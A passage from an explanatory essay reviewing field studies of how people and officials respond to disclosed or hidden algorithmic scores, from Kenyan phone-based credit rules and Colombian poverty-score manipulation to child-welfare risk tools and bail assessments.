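Texts were easier to fake than calls, and outgoing calls were easier than incoming ones, which need another person's help. Simple counts were easier to fake than averages or measures of variation. Some of the inputs that best predicted income or intelligence, such as the phone's average battery level, were also easy to change. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it about twice as easy to change her behaviour as someone at the 10th.

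The researchers also asked 171 people, including academics and online workers, to predict how Kenyans would respond. The costs implied by their answers had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. This is a difficulty for the test that Cofone and Strandburg proposed, which requires someone to judge how easily people can change a proxy. Still, in simulations, a rule trained on the forecast costs predicted income much better than a standard rule did, and predicted intelligence only negligibly worse.

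### What disclosure cost in accuracy

In the last weeks of the experiment, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings, about 10 dollars, if the model classed them as a particular type of person. Under a hidden rule, they knew only the type and the maximum reward. Under a disclosed rule, they also saw what each behaviour was worth and could try out different amounts on a calculator. Each rule used at most three behaviours so that people could read it on a small screen.

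The experimenters randomly assigned participants to a standard rule or a strategy-robust one. For income, the robust rule cut the deduction for sent texts by almost three quarters and replaced received texts with evening texts, which are slightly harder to fake. It barely changed the reward for outgoing calls.

The table shows the average prediction error across all types of person. This error is the typical gap between what the app paid people and what it would have paid them based on their true characteristics.

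| Rule | Error when hidden | Error when disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Strategy-robust | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule therefore raised its error by 23 percent (standard error 5.9 percentage points), so the true increase plausibly lies between about 11 and 35 percent. An organisation that switched from the hidden standard rule to a disclosed robust rule would see error rise by 9.3 percent (standard error 4.2 points). *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), an earlier version of the study, put this second figure at about 8 percent. Disclosing the robust rule raised its error by about 11 percent compared with keeping it hidden.

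So secrecy improved accuracy in this experiment even for a rule designed to be public. Ghalme and colleagues had found the opposite in their simulations, where applicants acted confidently on wrong guesses. The Kenyan participants also guessed badly: under hidden rules, only 38.5 percent of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the direction that the rule rewarded, fewer than if people had moved at random. Under disclosed rules, 75.4 percent did, although most of the changes were too small or too variable to be statistically significant. The bad guesses did little damage, perhaps because people changed their behaviour less when the rules were hidden, and because the payment rose smoothly with the score, so nobody could fall just short of a cut-off.

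The participants also did less harm to the standard rule than the researchers' model of behaviour had predicted. The model predicted an error of $7.78 for the disclosed standard rule, but the actual error was $4.64. Its prediction for the robust rule was close, at $4.02 compared with an actual error of $4.13. Björkegren and colleagues conclude that their method works by avoiding inputs that are easy to manipulate, and that a designer may not need to know exactly how hard each input is to manipulate.

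Much of the loss in accuracy came from differences in how much people changed their behavior. If everyone sent 11 fewer texts, a designer could correct for it without losing accuracy. But when some people cut their texts by 20 and others by 2, a high score may reflect skill at gaming instead of income. When the researchers' model left out the unexplained part of this variation, it predicted the errors of disclosed rules no better than assuming that nobody responded.

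Many firms keep a rule secret and retrain it as people learn to game it. Björkegren and colleagues simulated this policy too, using their measurements of how hard each behaviour is to fake. After about four rounds of retraining, the standard rule did almost as well as the robust one, but then it got worse. The rule for intelligence eventually became less accurate than it had been before any retraining. Dropping the behaviours that are easiest to fake also did worse than the robust method in simulations, because it discarded useful information.

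### How far the Kenyan figures carry

The experiment's 23 percent figure is a doubtful guide to other scores. Phone use explained only about 3 percent of the variation in income or in measured intelligence. Paying everyone the average would have raised the error for those two by no more than 2 percent, so even mild gaming could wipe out the benefit of using phone data. For income, the standard rule's error was $3.55 when the rule was hidden and $3.68 when it was disclosed, but each group had fewer than 100 participants, so the difference could be chance.

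The choice of targets probably pushed the average cost up. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) explain in the appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* that they favoured characteristics for which the standard and robust rules differed noticeably, and that these tend to be more sensitive to gaming. When they repeated the comparison among participants they had never paid for any of the behaviours in the rule, the disclosed rules did no worse than the hidden ones. The standard rule's error was $4.68 when disclosed and $5.12 when hidden, though the second figure has a standard error of 45 cents. This result may be noise, or people may need practice before they can game a rule well.

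Other features of the experiment probably limited gaming. Each offer lasted less than a week, which left little time to learn. The average payment, between 3 and 4 dollars, was close to the size of a typical Kenyan digital loan, but a mortgage applicant has far more to gain. No paid advisers taught participants how to pass. Björkegren and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report about a man who spent months studying a digital lender's approvals with 30 SIM cards, worked out its undisclosed rule and took 30,000 dollars in one day. Secrecy that confuses ordinary participants for a week can fail against someone with more time and more to gain.

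### A question about televisions

Governments that cannot observe incomes often use a proxy-means test, which estimates a household's poverty from things that are easier to see, such as its possessions. *The (lack of) Distortionary Effects of Proxy-Means Tests* (Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues, 2018) studied what happens when Indonesian households learn that a possession may count against them. In randomly chosen provinces, the government added questions about flat-screen televisions and SIM cards to a census of 25 million households that it used to target benefits.

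In a separate survey six months later, households in those provinces reported fewer televisions. Björkegren and colleagues, who cite the result, put the under-reporting at 16 percent. The effect later faded. Banerjee and colleagues found no change in television sales or in actual ownership of SIM cards, so people seem to have changed only their answers. Denying that one owns a television is easier than giving it up, and it has no consequences unless somebody checks.

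Nobody had told these households the weights or the cut-off, but they knew one input, and anyone can guess that owning an expensive television makes a household look less poor. Gaming happened here even though the weights were kept secret, as Cofone and Strandburg suggest they should be. The Kenyans under hidden rules knew what the model was meant to detect but not which behaviours it used, and they mostly guessed wrong.

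The experiment measured answers to a later survey, not benefits paid to the wrong people, so it does not show how much this dishonesty would cost a government. The households also answered for themselves, whereas in the Colombian case local officials had learned the formula.

### Borrowers who looked at their credit score

People may respond more usefully when a score depends on an input they cannot fake. *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* (Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman, 2021) reports a field experiment with more than 400,000 American student-loan borrowers. The researchers sent randomly selected borrowers messages saying they could view their FICO scores, the best-known credit scores in the United States, and compared these borrowers with others who received no such messages.

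The borrowers who got the messages made fewer late payments, and their scores rose. Both effects were small on average, but the average includes people who ignored the messages. In a survey of some participants, those who had received the messages were less likely to overestimate their score. Homonoff and colleagues suggest that the messages corrected people's excessive optimism about their credit.

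The drop in late payments is a clear improvement, and it is hard for borrowers to fake because the lender records whether a payment arrived. Lenders benefit from it whatever the borrowers' motives were.

The experiment tested the effect of prompting borrowers to look at their scores, which reveals much less than publishing the formula would. A borrower who sees a low score learns that something is wrong, and she can infer from general knowledge about credit that late payments are a likely cause. She does not learn how many points each input is worth, which is the information the Kenyan participants used.

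### People who behaved as the score predicted

Seeing a score can also change people's behaviour when they have nothing to gain from changing the score. In *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (Bauer and Gill, 2023), 566 online participants played the borrower in an investment game. An investor had 10 units of money, worth 10 cents each, and could keep them or hand them all over. If the investor handed them over, the borrower received 30 units and could return any amount, including nothing.

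Before the game, participants answered questions about themselves without knowing what the answers were for, so they had no reason to game them. A model that was right 63 percent of the time used the answers to predict whether each borrower would return more than 10 units, the amount at which the investor breaks even. Bauer and Gill compared five conditions:

- Borrowers received no prediction.
- The prediction came from the model, and the investor had seen it.
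- The prediction came from the model, and the investor had not seen it.
- The prediction came from human experts, and the investor had seen it.
- The prediction came from human experts, and the investor had not seen it.

Borrowers without a prediction returned 12.15 units on average. When the model predicted a generous repayment and the investor knew this, borrowers returned 13.45. When it predicted a poor repayment and the investor invested anyway, they returned 9.13, a quarter less than without a prediction.

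The change occurred mainly among people the model had apparently misjudged. Bauer and Gill used a separate survey question to classify borrowers by whether they were inclined to repay generously. Generous borrowers with a poor prediction returned 9.49 units instead of 13.73. Less generous ones with a good prediction returned 12.46 instead of 9.41, which cost them money. Correct predictions made no significant difference. However, among borrowers who received no prediction, the survey question correctly indicated who would return more than 10 units only 63.4 percent of the time, so some of the "wrong" predictions were probably right.

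Bauer and Gill offer two explanations. One is anchoring, which can affect the person being scored as well as an official. Borrowers treated the prediction as a hint about what people expected of them, and repayments shifted even when the investor had not seen it. The other is that a poor prediction let borrowers keep more money without feeling that they had let anyone down. Borrowers who learned that the investor had seen a poor prediction and invested anyway thought the investor expected only 5.79 units back, compared with 12.56 among borrowers without a prediction.

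The excuse worked only when the prediction came from a model. Borrowers who learned that an investor had ignored human experts also thought the investor expected little, but they returned 12.03 units, almost as much as with no prediction. They believed that investors trusted experts more than models, so ignoring the experts seemed kinder, though investors actually rated the two about equally. If a lender's staff override a model's score to approve someone and tell her so, they may make her less likely to repay.

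Disclosure also made the model look better than it was. Its predictions were 19.4 percent more accurate when borrowers knew them and knew that the investor had seen them, because some borrowers changed their behaviour to match the predictions. An auditor who only compared scores with later repayments would miss this effect. Detecting it would require a group of borrowers who had never seen their scores.

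The size of the effect in real lending is uncertain. Borrowers in the game had no contract and faced no penalty, and the session took about ten minutes. They also said how much they would return under each prediction before learning which one the model had made about them. This let Bauer and Gill observe reactions to predictions the model had not made, but seeing the two predictions side by side may have encouraged people to give different answers. The researchers expect smaller effects where people face consequences for not repaying.

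### What decides the response

The four experiments differ in country, stakes and length, so comparing them can suggest what produces each response but cannot prove it.

| Experiment | What people learned | What they could change | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | The formula | Phone use, but not their income | Gaming |
| Indonesia | One input | Their answer, or the possession itself | False answers |
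| US student loans | Their own score | Whether they paid on time | Improvement |
| Investment game | A prediction about them | How much they returned | Conforming to the prediction |

People gamed the score where they could change the input more easily than the thing it stood for, and where they knew which way to change it. In Kenya they learned this from the formula, and in Indonesia they could work it out by common sense. Behavior improved where the input was close to the outcome and someone else kept the record. The amount of detail disclosed seems to matter less than these conditions, since a single census question led to false answers and a credit score led to better payment.

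Conforming differs from the other two in its timing. In Kenya, people saw the rule before the app measured their behaviour, so they could still affect the score. In the investment game, the model had already made its prediction from earlier answers, so people could change only the outcome. Showing people a score after the decision therefore doesn't let them game that decision, but it may still influence what they do next.

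The woman in the loan example could respond in all three ways: by changing her email address, paying on time, or conforming to her score. If a lender with a 15 percent cut-off approves her and tells her only that the model gave her a 12 percent chance of default, she may conclude that the lender does not expect much of her. The lender could instead tell her about the missed payment without mentioning the prediction, but none of these experiments compared the two messages.

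## Studies of officials who saw the score and officials who did not

People who favor showing officials a model's scores assume that the officials will catch mistakes in them. The simplest test is to give officials the score in some cases, withhold it in others and compare their decisions. Researchers have done this in American courts and child-protection agencies.

### Bail decisions with and without a score

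In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or to demand cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment, a risk score that clerks calculate from age and criminal history, is meant to help the judge decide. It rates the person's risk of missing a court date and risk of committing a new crime, and it flags a raised risk of violence. A formula then uses these ratings to recommend a signature bond or cash bail, but the judge may ignore the recommendation.

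*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial of this score. Clerks calculated the score for every case but put it in the judge's file only for some. According to *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025), which reuses the trial's data, these were the even-numbered cases over 30 months. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 of the cases.

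| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge was more lenient than the recommendation | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge was harsher than the recommendation | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Judge demanded cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Seeing the score raised the judge's agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0). The judge demanded cash bail about as often as before, but from a slightly different set of people.

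It is harder to tell whether the decisions became more accurate, because nobody knows how a person who received cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Randomly assigning which cases come with scores avoids this problem. In an invented example, a judge decides 1,000 cases without scores and 1,000 with them, and gives 750 people in each group a signature bond. Of those 750, 150 miss court in the group without scores and 140 in the group with them. With scores, the judge has therefore given signature bonds to 10 fewer people who miss court and 10 more who turn up. Because random assignment made the two groups alike, this also means that 10 fewer people who would have turned up faced cash bail. Mistakes fall by 20 in total, however the other 250 people in each group would have behaved.

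Using this method, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the judge made mistakes at the same rate with or without the score. They also estimated that automatically following the recommendation would have led to more mistakes than the judge made, mainly by requiring cash bail from people who would have caused no trouble.

The trial could have missed a small improvement, since each group had fewer than 1,000 cases. The judge also saw the score in half the cases and may have applied its logic to the rest, which would hide an effect. The calculation also assumes that the judge never told an arrestee about the score. This matters because people may change their behaviour when they learn of a prediction, as Bauer and Gill's borrowers did.

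Trials in child protection have been more favourable. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised evaluation of 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who received a risk score alongside the usual records arranged more services and foster placements for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. Later referrals for maltreatment fell. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a field experiment in which giving workers access to a score halved the gaps in child harm between groups defined by race, ethnicity, gender or income.

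These results are a good argument for showing officials the score, but they do not support the premise about catching errors. The Northampton supervisors made better decisions by using the score, which is different from finding mistakes in it.

Green and Chen have studied the same question in laboratory experiments, where the decisions affect nobody. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) summarize such evidence as showing that people who see a model's predictions may predict better than they would alone but still do worse than the model, and that they may use its predictions in ways that widen racial gaps. The Dane County judge did better than the model, perhaps because a judge has information from a hearing and a police report.

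### The pull of a number already seen

A simple formula for anchoring, the shift of a judgement towards a number already seen, is

final estimate = (1 − *w*) · own estimate + *w* · score,

where *w* is the strength of the pull. Suppose an official would have put a family's risk at 6 on a scale of 20, but first sees a score of 16. If *w* is 0.3, she settles on 9. That makes her judgement worse if the true risk is 6 and better if it is 12. Anchoring can therefore help where the score is more accurate than the official, but it weakens her as a check on the score.

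Anchoring does the most damage where an agency relies on two people to judge separately. Suppose a screener and an investigator each misjudge one safe family in five as dangerous. If their mistakes are independent, both will misjudge 1 safe family in 25. If both follow the same score, and it is wrong equally often, both will misjudge 1 in 5. An agency can avoid this by hiding the score from the investigator.

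The Dane County figures fit anchoring, since agreement rose and accuracy did not, but they would look the same if judges deliberately gave the recommendation some weight. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe more direct evidence from Maryland, where human errors led to wrong sentencing recommendations. Judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly low for violent offences, but discounted those that were mistakenly high.

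### Who sees the score in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016. When someone phones to report a child at risk, a call screener and a supervisor decide whether to screen the report in, which means sending an investigator to the family. The tool searches the county's records on everyone involved, including jail bookings and earlier welfare reports, and produces a score from 1 to 20. The first version's score combined the risk that a court would remove a child from home within two years with the risk of another report. The current version predicts only removal.

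The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) states that only the screener and the supervisor can see the score, not investigators or the courts. At the time, the county was considering showing it to investigation managers because too many high-risk families were still going without services. But the department's *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024) says that no investigator or caseworker sees it.

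The county gave reasons unrelated to gaming for withholding the score from investigators. The Associated Press (2017) reported that the county wanted to avoid biasing them. In *Ethical Analysis*, an ethics review the county commissioned, Dare and Gambrill (2017) advised giving scores only to trained staff who needed them. They worried that a high score would stigmatise a family and that staff would look for evidence to confirm it. The FAQ also mentions stigma, and adds a concern that wider use could give one approach too much weight.

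The county also published much of what someone trying to game the model would want. Its methodology report, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), lists the model's variables in an appendix. An organisation worried about gaming would be more likely to do the reverse, showing staff individual scores and keeping the formula secret.

Screeners would in any case find it difficult to game the score. They cannot edit it, and most inputs come from records that other agencies hold. However, the second version added details of the current allegation, which screeners record themselves. The county made this change at the screeners' request, and they trusted the score more as a result, but it also gave them some influence over an input.

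Keeping the score from investigators also allows their findings to serve as a test of it. If they knew the score, they might open a case because it was high, making the tool look accurate. The county's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) reports a comparison by Stanford researchers of about 31,000 children reported by callers before the tool arrived and about 34,000 reported afterwards. Screeners investigated no larger a share of children than before, but more of the children they chose turned out to need help. Because the investigators had not seen the scores, the evaluation treats this as a real improvement in the choice of families. The study compared two periods and was not a randomised trial, so other changes in the county may have contributed.

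### When the screen showed the wrong score

Scores in the top range carry a "mandatory screen-in" label, but a supervisor can override it. The county's figures for the first version, covering December 2016 to November 2018, show how often staff departed from the score.

| Score shown | Reports investigated | Investigated reports that led to services |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 31% | 35% |
| Medium | 42% | 37% |
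| High | 47% | 41% |
| Mandatory | 61% | 45% |
| No score | 23% | 29% |

Staff dropped more than a third of the "mandatory" reports and investigated almost a third of the low-scoring ones. The low-scoring families they investigated needed services nearly as often as the high-scoring ones, which suggests that many of these choices were sensible. The table does not cover the families they decided not to investigate.

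A technical fault provided a better test. For more than a year, the system entered some inputs wrongly, often recording a zero for a family that had a history, so screeners saw some incorrect scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues later calculated the correct scores and compared both these and the displayed scores with the decisions in a set of 11,802 reports. Most of the errors were small.

Screeners made their best decisions when the displayed score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those whose true score was higher and about 30 percent of the rest. Investigators who had not seen the scores then opened a case for more than half of the investigated reports with a higher true score, compared with 15 percent of the other investigated reports.

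Staff corrected scores that were too high less than scores that were too low. They investigated 66 percent of all reports that the screen labelled mandatory and 57 percent of those it labelled mandatory by mistake. The gap shows that staff resisted wrong labels somewhat, but they still investigated most of the mislabelled reports. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no clear sign that staff corrected overstated scores below the top range. The Maryland judges had the opposite tendency. Officials may be quicker to reject the mistakes they fear most, and a call screener would most fear leaving a child in danger.

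De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the corrections mainly to the screeners' access to the original records, which still held the right information, and to their earlier experience of working without a score. This explanation weakens the argument that officials must see a score to correct it. A screener who ignored the score and read the original records would also have investigated the families with understated scores, because the faulty calculation had not affected those records.

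The comparison is also flawed because some recalculated scores differed only because information about the case had changed since the call, for example when staff identified a different adult as the suspected abuser. Screeners may have heard such facts on the phone before the facts reached the database. If so, they had information that the tool lacked, which is useful but is not the same as spotting a miscalculation.

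### What screeners knew about the tool

The screen showed Allegheny's staff a score without the inputs behind it. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that staff might have noticed the fault if they had seen the inputs, because a zero would look odd for a family with a long history. But they also warn that staff might have trusted this neat summary and stopped opening the files.

A survey in the county's FAQ suggests the second worry is realistic. More than 60 percent of screeners said they rarely or never searched the records further when a score was high. Some had already done the search, but others saw no need because the score used the same data. Nearly three-quarters said they occasionally saw a score that seemed inaccurate, and another 11 percent said they often did. Some told a supervisor or the technical staff, and the county later added a way to report surprising scores.

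In the same survey, 89 percent of screeners said that they understood which data went into the score. Later research found much less understanding. Saxena and Guha (2023), in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, describe a study by Kawakami and colleagues in which screeners had been told little about how the tool worked and considered it unreliable because it behaved unexpectedly. The screeners made a shared game of guessing how it worked. The county's FAQ does not mention gaming as a reason for telling staff so little. If the county did aim to stop screeners from learning the rule, the game shows that they were trying to learn it anyway.

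Even well-informed screeners would miss some of the tool's faults because they see one family at a time. The ACLU, an American civil-liberties organisation, analysed the tool as a whole and found that it could rate households higher if someone with a disability lived there. It also found that other designs might have discriminated less with about the same accuracy. Finding these problems requires comparing many families or rebuilding the model.

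Racial disparities are also hard to see in individual cases. The Associated Press (2022) reported research from Carnegie Mellon University showing that the tool had flagged a disproportionate number of Black children for mandatory investigation, and that staff disagreed with its scores about a third of the time. Saxena and Guha cite the researchers' conclusion that these overrides reduced the racial gap. The county's own evaluation found that racial gaps in opened cases shrank after it introduced the tool. The two findings are compatible because the university team compared the tool alone with staff who used it, while the county compared staff decisions before and after they had the tool.

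### Recorded discussions in Douglas County

Statistics about decisions can't show what officials thought when they saw a score. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) examines transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, in which teams of caseworkers discussed 207 reports of maltreatment. The county randomly chose which teams could see a score from 1 to 20. Those teams discussed the family's history and the new report and reached an initial view before opening the score, which kept the score from anchoring that view.

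Caseworkers treated a score that matched their view as confirmation and never questioned it, although a score can be wrong even when the caseworker agrees with it. They found scores in the middle of the range of little use. One said of a 12, "I don't know what that means." The screen also showed the percentage of children at each score who later went into care, which was below 5 percent for scores under 9 and 35 percent for a score of 20. The teams could have used these percentages to set a cut-off, but they discussed only the score.

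Caseworkers explained away very high or low scores that contradicted them. They argued that the tool gave too much weight to old events, or that it could not take into account that a parent was already seeing a counsellor. Some of this criticism was sound. The model did not use the current report, so a child with a fresh injury and no history could get a score of 1. In other cases the caseworkers misunderstood the tool. Some assumed that a parent's criminal record had raised a score, but this model did not include criminal records.

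Eiermann and colleagues found only two reports in which a score changed the decision. In one, the team had planned to take no action on an allegation of physical abuse but reconsidered some unexplained cuts after seeing a score of 16. In the other, a score of 20 led the team to refer a new allegation of sexual abuse to colleagues already investigating the family. Both changes were towards investigation. Across the transcripts, scores and decisions had no statistically significant association.

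The study does not show whether the caseworkers were right to keep their original judgments, because it did not track what happened to the children. It covers one county soon after the county began using the tool, and the caseworkers knew that researchers were recording them. It also did not compare teams who saw the score last with teams who saw it first, so the order may not explain why the scores had so little effect. But it suggests a drawback to protecting officials from anchoring. Officials who have already committed to a view may treat a contrary score as a fault in the tool instead of a reason to reconsider.

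### Caseworkers who changed the inputs

Officials who distrust a score can also change the facts that go into it. Saxena and Guha spent two years observing a child-welfare agency in Wisconsin that used the Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths (CANS) assessment. Caseworkers rate a foster child on 104 items, using information from the foster parents. Professionals designed the form to share information about a child's needs. The state later attached an algorithm that uses the answers to recommend mental-health services, choose the level of foster care and set the foster parents' pay. In an earlier study, *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021), 17 of 20 participants recognised CANS as the "rate-setting tool".

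Caseworkers changed the ratings for several reasons:

- **To record a need that the form missed.** The form covers a child's behaviour over the past 30 days. One child became severely depressed every year around the holidays, and a foster parent had to give up work to provide care. Staff raised the ratings in advance.
- **To keep a child in a good home.** Pay was low and foster homes were scarce, so staff exaggerated a child's needs to raise the payment and avoid another move.
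- **To satisfy foster parents.** A supervisor said that some foster parents who had received 1,500 dollars for one child demanded the same for the next, and put pressure on caseworkers to rate the child higher.

Experienced colleagues taught newcomers how to do this without attracting attention. Saxena and Guha call it gamification but prefer "repair work", because caseworkers were trying to make a badly designed tool work for families. Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, also mention gaming the inputs and overriding the result as two ways caseworkers deal with a tool's errors.

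The holiday case comes closest to oversight. The need was real, the form had no place for it, and the caseworker's change made the decision more accurate. By the same standard, inflating a child's needs to match an earlier payment is gaming, because those needs have not changed. Raising the ratings to prevent a move is harder to classify. It may well be good for the child, but the score is meant to measure the child's needs, and the caseworker is reporting needs that do not exist.

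All three are harder to review than an open override. When a supervisor in Allegheny County overrides a mandatory label, the county documents and reviews the decision. When a caseworker in Wisconsin changes a rating, the file shows an ordinary assessment, and a reviewer cannot tell whether the caseworker changed it because the child was depressed or because the foster parent wanted 1,500 dollars. Saxena and Guha found that false ratings also led the agency to send some children to services they did not need, and that its data no longer reflected children's real mental health. Those data would mislead anyone who used them to check or retrain the algorithm.

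The agency's rules probably encouraged the practice. In Saxena and Guha's study, 80 percent of participants said they had to use the level of foster care the algorithm recommended, even when no suitable home was available. Unlike Allegheny's screeners, who could openly depart from a score but had little control over its inputs, the Wisconsin caseworkers controlled the inputs and had little freedom to depart from the result. Hiding the score from them would not have solved the problem, since they knew that worse ratings brought more money. An agency could do more by allowing overrides with written reasons and by setting foster parents' pay separately from the assessment of the child.

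### What officials need besides the number

An official who sees only a score can compare it with her own impression, but if the two differ, she can't tell which is wrong. The Douglas County caseworkers usually decided that the score was wrong. To judge between them, an official needs facts that did not come from the calculation that produced the score, such as those Allegheny's screeners had in the original files.

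Showing officials the model's inputs along with the score would have corrected the Douglas County caseworkers' belief that criminal records counted. But officials might then read the summary instead of the file, a risk that De-Arteaga and colleagues describe. An agency can reduce that risk by requiring officials to write a short judgement before they see the score, though they may then defend what they have written.

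Officials also need to find out what happened after they overrode a score. Otherwise, when a caseworker overrides a score of 19, neither she nor her agency can learn whether she was right. Allegheny County can partly check its screeners' choices against the findings of investigators who never saw the score, but only for the families it investigates. For the reports that staff screen out, it must rely on later signs of harm, such as another call or a hospital visit.

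## Welfare and bank records where staff could see what passed the cut-off

The Wisconsin caseworkers sometimes altered a child's ratings to account for a real need the tool had missed. Local officials in Colombia and loan officers at a European bank also controlled the data behind a score, but they could gain votes or bonuses from a particular result. Researchers later obtained both sets of records and could see what had happened around the cut-off.

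### A poverty score in Colombia

In the early 1990s the Colombian government set up a Census of the Poor, known by its Spanish acronym SISBEN, to decide who should receive social benefits. Interviewers went door to door in poorer neighbourhoods, asking about housing, utilities, schooling, income and family. A computer program turned about 24 of the answers into a score from 0, the poorest, to 100. An urban family with a score of 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance and, after 2002, other help such as food for the elderly.

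The national government supplied the questionnaire and the program, but each municipality decided when to hold interviews and processed the answers itself. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) examines about 18 million of the resulting records on urban residents, dating from 1994 to 2003.

In the early years, many Colombians thought that an interview was enough to qualify for benefits. Municipalities held unusually large numbers of interviews around mayoral elections, most noticeably before the 1997 election. Camacho and Conover call this strategic but not necessarily corrupt. Some time after July 1997, municipal administrators received the scoring formula in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998 on, far more families scored just below the cut-off than just above it.

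### How a break reveals manipulation

Families' housing and schooling don't change abruptly at a score of 47, so if nobody alters the scores, a census should find about as many families at 48 as at 47. Suppose there are 1,000 families at each score from 45 to 50, and an official takes three points off 300 families at each score from 48 to 50. There are now 1,300 families at each score from 45 to 47 and 700 at each score from 48 to 50. An auditor who counts the families at each score will notice the sudden drop after 47, even without knowing which families the official moved.

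Camacho and Conover estimated the size of this drop for each year. It was close to zero from 1994 to 1997, with estimates between 0.02 and 0.08 that could easily be chance. It jumped to 0.87 in 1998 and reached 1.68 in 2001.

They checked several innocent explanations for the break. To test whether the formula itself produces more scores just below 47 than just above it, they worked out how many of the roughly 16 billion possible sets of answers lead to each score, and found no jump at 47. Colombia's recession in 1999 could also have made more families poor. But when they applied the same formula to household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, whose answers did not decide anyone's benefits, the scores showed no break at the cut-off.

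Municipalities might also have become better at finding poor families, or might have left their poorest neighbourhoods until last. Camacho and Conover found that the number of interviews in both poorer and richer neighbourhoods stayed fairly steady, apart from peaks around elections. A recession or better targeting would also lower scores in general, rather than cluster them on one side of a single number.

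The method does not detect an official who gives families scores far below the cut-off, and it does not show whether the family, the interviewer or the mayor's office changed the data. A break also undermines the common practice of evaluating a benefit by comparing people just below a cut-off with people just above it. In Colombia, the families just below 47 included some whom officials had put there.

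### Altered answers and repeated families

To find out how officials lowered the scores, Camacho and Conover recalculated every score from the recorded answers. Most matched the scores on file, and the recalculated scores had the same break at 47. So in most municipalities someone had changed the answers rather than overwritten the score, and an auditor who only checked the arithmetic would have found little wrong.

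The manipulation was cruder in a few places. Four municipalities recorded whole-number scores that the formula cannot produce, all below the cut-off. More than 14,000 families, most of them in eight municipalities, had zeros for every part of the score.

Officials could also find one set of answers that passed and keep reusing it. Camacho and Conover looked for families whose results on all four parts of the score exactly matched those of another family in the same municipality and month, and flagged the places and months where such matches were most common. This picked out about 415,000 people. Of these, 97 percent scored below 47, compared with about half of the people in the 1993 survey, and 91 percent were interviewed after 1997.

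Some matches are natural, since neighbours in similar houses may lead similar lives. That cannot explain the records from one municipality, which show interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day. These people came from different neighbourhoods, yet the records list the same schooling, earnings, possessions and score of 31 for all of them, along with the same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry clerk. Because 31 is far below the cut-off, these cases do not contribute to the break at 47.

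Camacho and Conover roughly estimate that three million people had altered scores, about a third of the number who should have qualified. They put the cost at around 7 percent of the health and social security budget. Some of this money went to people who were not well off. The average family with a score of 47 had a monthly income of about 49 dollars per member, and a family at 50 was probably not much richer. Camacho and Conover accept that altered scores may have helped some people in real need, but point out that officials who trade benefits for votes have little reason to choose the neediest.

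The release of the formula was not an experiment, and at about the same time the public was learning that a family needed a low score as well as an interview. That made a low score a more valuable favour. Municipal staff also processed the interviews themselves, so they could in principle have found passing answers by trial and error before 1997. Even so, the break was absent for four years and large in the fifth, just after the pamphlet. This is strong evidence that the formula made cheating easier.

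### Elections, newspapers and community groups

Households can lie about their own possessions, as some did in Indonesia, but the timing in Colombia suggests that politicians were involved. In the six months before a mayoral election, the break was larger where the previous contest had been close. When that contest was closer by one standard deviation, a typical difference between municipalities, the break was 0.18 standard deviations larger. Camacho and Conover found no such link in the preceding six months, or in the same months a year earlier. This pattern fits a mayor's party seeking votes before an election better than families seeking health insurance, which they want all the time. The result is based on only 132 observations.

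Camacho and Conover also tested whether local scrutiny limited the cheating, using the number of community organisations in each municipality and the circulation of *El Tiempo*, the main national newspaper. Breaks were smaller where either figure was higher, but only by 0.04 to 0.09 standard deviations for a one-standard-deviation difference. Places with many newspaper readers also differ from others in many other ways, and the circulation figures date from 2004, after the census had ended. The abstract of the journal version (2011) keeps the finding about elections but does not mention newspapers or community groups. This evidence is too weak to justify relying on the local press to protect a scoring system.

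### Loan officers who could try again

The employee in the invented loan example, who raises an applicant's recorded income until her score passes, has real counterparts. In *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013) studied 242,011 consumer loan applications made to a major European bank between May 2008 and June 2010.

A loan officer typed in the applicant's details, and the bank's system returned a rating from 1 (best) to 24 (worst). The system automatically refused anyone whose rating was worse than the cut-off. The officer could not override a refusal, but could change the details and ask for another rating. Officers made 442,255 scoring attempts, an average of 1.83 per application, and scored one application 69 times.

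The officers had good reason to persist. The bank paid them bonuses of up to a quarter of their salary, based on how much they lent and on what terms, but not on whether the borrowers repaid. Making an extra loan earned an officer about 20 times as much as improving the rating of an existing loan by one step. The bank also ranked its officers against each other at least weekly.

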